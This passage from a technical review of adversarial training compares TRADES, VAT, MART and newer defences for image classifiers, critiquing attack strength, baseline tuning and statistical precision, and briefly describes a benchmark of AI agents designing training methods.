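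This choice of ε also did not serve VAT's original purpose of improving clean accuracy. VAT had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training with ε = 0.5 (95.16% against 94.92%), but lower with ε = 1.

Cohen and Giryes also varied the length of training. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 71.88% after 100 epochs, 67.96% after 200 and 68.92% after 300. On SVHN, it fell from 70.88% after 100 epochs to 41.04% after 200 because of severe robust overfitting. VAT improved slightly with longer training, from 15.00% after 100 epochs to 20.08% after 300. Cohen and Giryes therefore trained TRADES for 100 epochs and VAT for 300 on CIFAR-10. They did not vary β.

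#### Results under plain and adaptive attacks

The plain PGD attack took 100 steps of 0.003. It computed its perturbations on the network alone, without taking account of ARF's altered copies or its forest. Cohen and Giryes then tried attacks designed for ARF:

- A-PGD averages the signs of the gradients over the 256 altered copies, so that the perturbation works on most of them. It doesn't use the forest.
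- BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) also attacks the forest. A forest has no gradients, so the attacker trains a small neural network to imitate it and backpropagates through the imitation.

The last column below gives each defence's lowest accuracy under any of their ten L∞ attacks with a budget of at most 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | A-PGD | BPDA | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
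| TRADES | 86.64% | 71.84% | 77.76% | 84.00% | 71.84% |
| VAT | 94.00% | 20.08% | 54.84% | 58.80% | 20.08% |
| ARF | 93.76% | 77.88% | 22.32% | 8.80% | 8.80% |
| TRADES with ARF | 84.28% | 76.24% | 73.24% | 82.80% | 73.24% |
| VAT with ARF | 92.60% | 82.36% | 54.64% | 63.60% | 54.64% |

In the PGD column, the attacker knew everything about TRADES but only part of ARF. Under those conditions, ARF beats TRADES by six points, and VAT with ARF has the best result. When the attacker had full knowledge of both, ARF fell to 8.80%.

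Cohen and Giryes reported this as a limitation and suggested that a defender could keep the forest secret. That would help little, because A-PGD reduced ARF's accuracy to 22.32% without using the forest. They also showed that ARF still works against an attack left out when fitting the forest, reaching 78.16% accuracy under PGD. However, the attacks in that test all ignored the altered copies, so the result didn't predict how well ARF would do against an attacker who knew about them.

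Adding ARF to TRADES raised the lowest score by 1.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 points. With 2,500 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 72% is about 0.9 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

Adding ARF to VAT seems to help much more, raising the lowest score from 20.08% to 54.64%. This gain is doubtful, though, because A-PGD missed many errors that plain PGD found. Without ARF, plain PGD reduced the VAT network's score to 20.08%, whereas A-PGD reduced it only to 54.84%. This is partly because A-PGD targets the altered copies instead of the image itself, but it also ran for only ten iterations. A longer adaptive attack might lower the score of VAT with ARF considerably further.

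#### Why these figures don't match the original TRADES results

An accuracy of 71.84% under attack would be remarkably high for a ResNet-34 trained without extra data. Zhang and colleagues measured only 49.14% on a WideResNet under PGD-20 with the same β and budget.

The main reason is probably that the PGD attack was targeted, meaning it pushed each input towards one particular wrong class. Suppose a perturbation within the budget can turn a cat into a dog but not into any of the other eight classes. An attack with a randomly chosen target then aims at "dog" only one time in nine and usually fails otherwise. The untargeted PGD that Zhang and colleagues used can move towards whichever class is easiest to reach. Cohen and Giryes don't specify how they chose the targets.

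Their Square Attack was untargeted, but it was probably also weak. It left TRADES at 80.92% accuracy, while the version in AutoAttack reduced the original β = 6 network to 59.43%.

Other choices made the TRADES baseline less robust. Cohen and Giryes set β to 1 instead of 6. They also used a weight decay of 0.0001 for every network, a value that had greatly reduced robustness in experiments by Pang, Yang and colleagues. The weak attack therefore overstated the robustness of a weakly trained baseline, and the two effects can't be separated afterwards.

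The tests that need the most compute are also the least precise. Every score under BPDA is a multiple of 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that this attack ran on only 250 images. If so, the standard error of the 63.60% score for VAT with ARF would be about three percentage points.

The same table includes attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack reduced accuracy to 0.56% for TRADES and 84.36% for ARF. An attacker with no limit can always change an image enough to cause an error, so a low accuracy doesn't mean that a defence is weak. The average length of the successful perturbations is more informative. It was 0.80 for the ordinary network, 1.67 for VAT and 1.99 for TRADES, so the attacker had to change images about two and a half times as much to fool TRADES as to fool the ordinary network. ARF probably did well because this attack stops just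 past the network's decision boundary, where a slight rotation or blur can move the image back across it.

### MART, a loss built on TRADES

Many newer papers also compare their methods with misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), from 2020. MART combines PGD adversarial training with a weighted form of the TRADES penalty. Let p be the prediction on the clean image and p′ the prediction on the perturbed one. The loss is

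−log p′_y − log(1 − largest other p′) + β · (1 − p_y) · KL(p ‖ p′)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the perturbed image. The second grows as the probability of the most likely wrong class rises. If p′ is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the first class is correct, this term is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. If p′ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), it is −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29, although the correct class has the same probability.

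The third term is the TRADES penalty multiplied by 1 − p_y, the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes on the clean image. An image classified correctly with 95% confidence gets a factor of 0.05, and one whose correct class has a probability of 20% gets a factor of 0.8. The factor changes gradually and is never exactly zero in practice, so the penalty also applies to correctly classified images, although Wang and Liu summarise MART as adding the boundary error only for misclassified ones.

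TRADES multiplies its regularisation term by the same factor for every image. MART uses the true label when it searches for adversarial examples, which avoids the problems of the label-free search in TRADES. But MART needs a label for every training image, and its loss has no cross-entropy term on clean images.

### Recent comparisons under AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues retrained four baselines with the same code as their method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), which uses smaller perturbations for images near the decision boundary. One baseline, consistency adversarial training, makes two altered versions of each image, such as different crops, perturbs both, and penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two. The table gives averages over three runs on a ResNet-18.

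| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-10 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% | 49.83% | 25.00% |
| Consistency adversarial training | 83.42% | 53.20% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
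| RAAT | 83.69% | 54.55% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

On CIFAR-10, MART beats TRADES by 1.5 points under PGD-10 but trails it by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. The ranking also reverses on a WideResNet-28-10. PGD resembles the attack that MART trains against, so a test with PGD alone would rank the two methods in the wrong order. On CIFAR-100, MART leads TRADES by half a point under AutoAttack but has 5.6 points lower clean accuracy.

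RAAT has the best AutoAttack result in both columns, but on CIFAR-10 it leads consistency adversarial training by only 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points in robust accuracy. The robust gain is about the size of its standard error over three runs, so it may be due to chance. TRADES, the most common baseline, was not the strongest one here.

The ranking also depends on how researchers combine the two accuracies. On CIFAR-10, TRADES beats PGD adversarial training by 0.9 points under AutoAttack, but PGD training has the higher average of clean and robust accuracy, 64.8% to 63.6%. Wang and colleagues also use the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower of the two figures:

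2 × clean × robust / (clean + robust)

By this measure, PGD training leads by only 0.2 points, 59.8% to 59.6%. Using the simple average means assuming that an attacker supplies half of all inputs, and there is little reason to assume this in most applications.

Wang and colleagues compared their method, RAAT, with nine other methods on CIFAR-100, using results from earlier papers instead of retraining them. RAAT had the highest average accuracy, although three of the nine were more robust under AutoAttack. This comparison is weaker evidence because the training recipes differed. To account for this, they also rebuilt RAAT on the code of a strong rival, ReBAT. On CIFAR-10, this version reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT.

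Plain PGD training with weight averaging had 83.50% and 49.89% in the same comparison, about three points more robust than the PGD baseline in the table above. The network was a slightly different kind of ResNet-18, but much of the difference probably comes from averaging. A researcher who adds weight averaging to a new method but not to the baseline could therefore report a gain of this size without improving the loss function.

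#### A benchmark with shared training settings

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares seven methods with the same network, image augmentation, training budget and three random seeds. It also measures whether a network is uncertain about its mistakes, which matters for selective classification, where a system may refer difficult cases to a person instead of answering.

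Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) keeps the form of TRADES, adding to the loss on clean images β times a penalty on the largest change in the network's output under an allowed perturbation. The network outputs a positive number for each class, and these numbers define a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. The network is more certain when all the numbers are larger. The penalty compares the logarithms of these numbers on the clean and perturbed images, so it also penalises changes in certainty that leave the class probabilities the same.

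They measured uncertainty with the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). This is the average share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong as it moves from accepting only its most certain predictions to accepting all of them, so lower is better.

AUGRC partly reflects accuracy alone. A network with error rate e that gives every error lower confidence than every correct prediction has an AUGRC of e²/2. TRADES had an error rate of 47.08% under AutoAttack, so its lowest possible AUGRC was 11.08%, but its actual AUGRC was 12.82%. The excess of 1.74 points comes from errors made with too much confidence. The table gives this excess for CIFAR-10 on a WideResNet-34-10 with basic augmentation. EV-AT includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

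| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | Excess over best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 0.62 |
| PGD adversarial training with AWP | 85.28% | 53.57% | 11.64% | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 12.82% | 1.74 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 1.51 |
| Decoupled KL loss | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27% | 1.67 |
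| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 0.75 |

TRADES is 1.3 points more accurate under attack than PGD adversarial training, but worse at separating its errors from its correct predictions. TRADES with AWP and the decoupled KL loss share this weakness. Sournac and colleagues concluded that higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring better uncertainty estimates. In another test with stronger augmentation, TRADES with AWP could give predictions for only 26% of the attacked images at an allowed risk of 5%.

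EV-AT includes AWP, so the fair baseline is TRADES with AWP. Against that baseline, EV-AT gains 3.3 points of clean accuracy but is 0.5 points less robust. Comparing it with plain TRADES makes it look better, with gains of 3.6 points in clean accuracy and 2.5 points under AutoAttack.

In an ablation experiment with AugMix augmentation, EV-AT's average of clean and robust accuracy was 71.51%, compared with 68.50% for TRADES with AWP. EV-AT's average fell to 68.46% without AWP and to 69.56% when ordinary cross-entropy replaced the new clean loss, so both AWP and the new loss contributed.

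TRADES was unreliable with AugMix. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 47.71% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.76 points, compared with 0.18 for PGD adversarial training. At least one run must have been much less robust than the others, which resembles the unstable TRADES runs reported in 2024. A single TRADES run with these settings could easily be a bad one, and using it as the baseline would overstate a new defence's improvement.

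#### A comparison in a different norm

Wei and colleagues report 64.93% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and 70.47% for their own method. Wang and colleagues report only 47.62% for a TRADES network with the same architecture. The main difference is that Wei and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 but ran AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Their comparison between methods can still be valid for L2 attacks, but their figures aren't comparable with L∞ results.

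Their baselines may also have been poorly trained. On CIFAR-100, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 46.46% with a ResNet-18 but only 36.17% with the larger ResNet-50, which suggests unsuitable training settings, perhaps the learning rate of 0.0003. Wang and colleagues reached 55.39% with a ResNet-18.

One of their experiments is meant to isolate the effect of the loss used to search for perturbations. They label PGD adversarial training "CE only", TRADES "KL only" and their own combined search "CE + KL". But the experiment can't show how much of their method's 5.2-point improvement over TRADES comes from the search, because the two methods also update the weights differently. Their method trains on clean and perturbed images with true labels, while TRADES uses the KL penalty instead of labels on the perturbed images.

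### TRADES as a starting point for AI agents

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better machine learning methods. In one of its 140 tasks, an agent must design a training method that improves robust accuracy under the L∞ norm while maintaining clean accuracy. The agent receives the full code for five baselines: ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, TRADES, MART and TRADES with AWP.

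The task has four settings: a small network on MNIST, two different networks on CIFAR-10, and one on CIFAR-100. The rules for all tasks aim to ensure that any gain comes from the method:

- The agent may edit only the part of the code that defines the method. Shared settings such as the number of epochs and the batch size stay within fixed ranges.
- Each baseline must reproduce its published performance in the benchmark's code. If it doesn't, the researchers revise the task.
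- If they reduce the scale of a task to save computation, the known ranking of the baselines must stay the same.
- The agent can't search the web, and in the main experiments it may run at most three tests before it submits.

For each metric, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The benchmark takes the geometric mean over the settings, which penalises a method that fails on one of them. Scores of 60, 60, 60 and 10 have an ordinary average of 47.5 but a geometric mean of 38.

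Lyu and colleagues report results by group of tasks, and adversarial training is in a group of eight that also includes attacks, privacy and removing learned information. The best human baselines scored 45.6 on this group, and the best of five agents, GPT-5.4, scored 39.4. Testing and revising helped GPT-5.4 improve from an average of 31.8 on its first attempts. Newer models have replaced the ones tested since May 2026, when the results were reported, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

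Experts reviewed the agents' submissions across the benchmark and found that most of them recombined parts of the baselines. An agent that did this here would probably produce another variant of TRADES, as many human researchers have. It is important that the baselines include TRADES with AWP, so that an agent can't win just by adding AWP to TRADES.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test has to attack the whole defence, including any step that alters the image or processes the network's output. A useful check is to run both the adaptive attack and ordinary PGD on the same defence and keep the lower accuracy. If the adaptive attack is weaker, as A-PGD was against VAT, it needs more iterations or a better loss. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. This can give a lower accuracy than the strongest single attack, because different attacks may succeed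 on different images.

The baseline should first come close to its published accuracy under the same attack, as MLS-Bench requires. A TRADES network several points below comparable published results needs better training before it can serve as a baseline. Researchers should then use the same additions, such as AWP, weight averaging and extra data, for the baseline and the new defence, tune each with equal effort, and choose the settings on images held back from training. Cohen and Giryes chose the VAT budget on the same 2,500 images used for the final results, which gave VAT a slight advantage.

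Tuning TRADES as thoroughly as a newer defence includes tuning β, and the two should be compared at the same clean accuracy. This can favour the newer defence. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, RAAT's clean accuracy was four points higher than that of TRADES. If lowering β reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack as much as it did under PGD in the original β sweep, a TRADES network with RAAT's clean accuracy would have about 45% robust accuracy, and RAAT's lead would grow from 0.3 to about 3 points. PGD adversarial training, with 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy, would then be the harder baseline to beat.

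The number of images and runs limits how small a difference a test can detect. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images, 1 point with 2,500 and 3.2 points with 250. Testing both networks on the same images helps, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If two networks disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and the first is right on 550 of those and the second on 450, the first leads by 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.3.

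Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.2 points. A lead of 0.5 points is then fairly convincing, but a lead of 0.2 points is not. Reporting every run also reveals unstable TRADES runs, which an average can hide.

When researchers use VAT as a baseline under L∞ attacks, they should give it an L∞ budget and several search steps, as Uesato and colleagues did. It then differs from TRADES mainly in holding the clean prediction fixed during the weight update, so comparing them measures the effect of that choice. Researchers should test the original VAT, which uses an L2 budget and a single search step, on clean accuracy after training with few labels.
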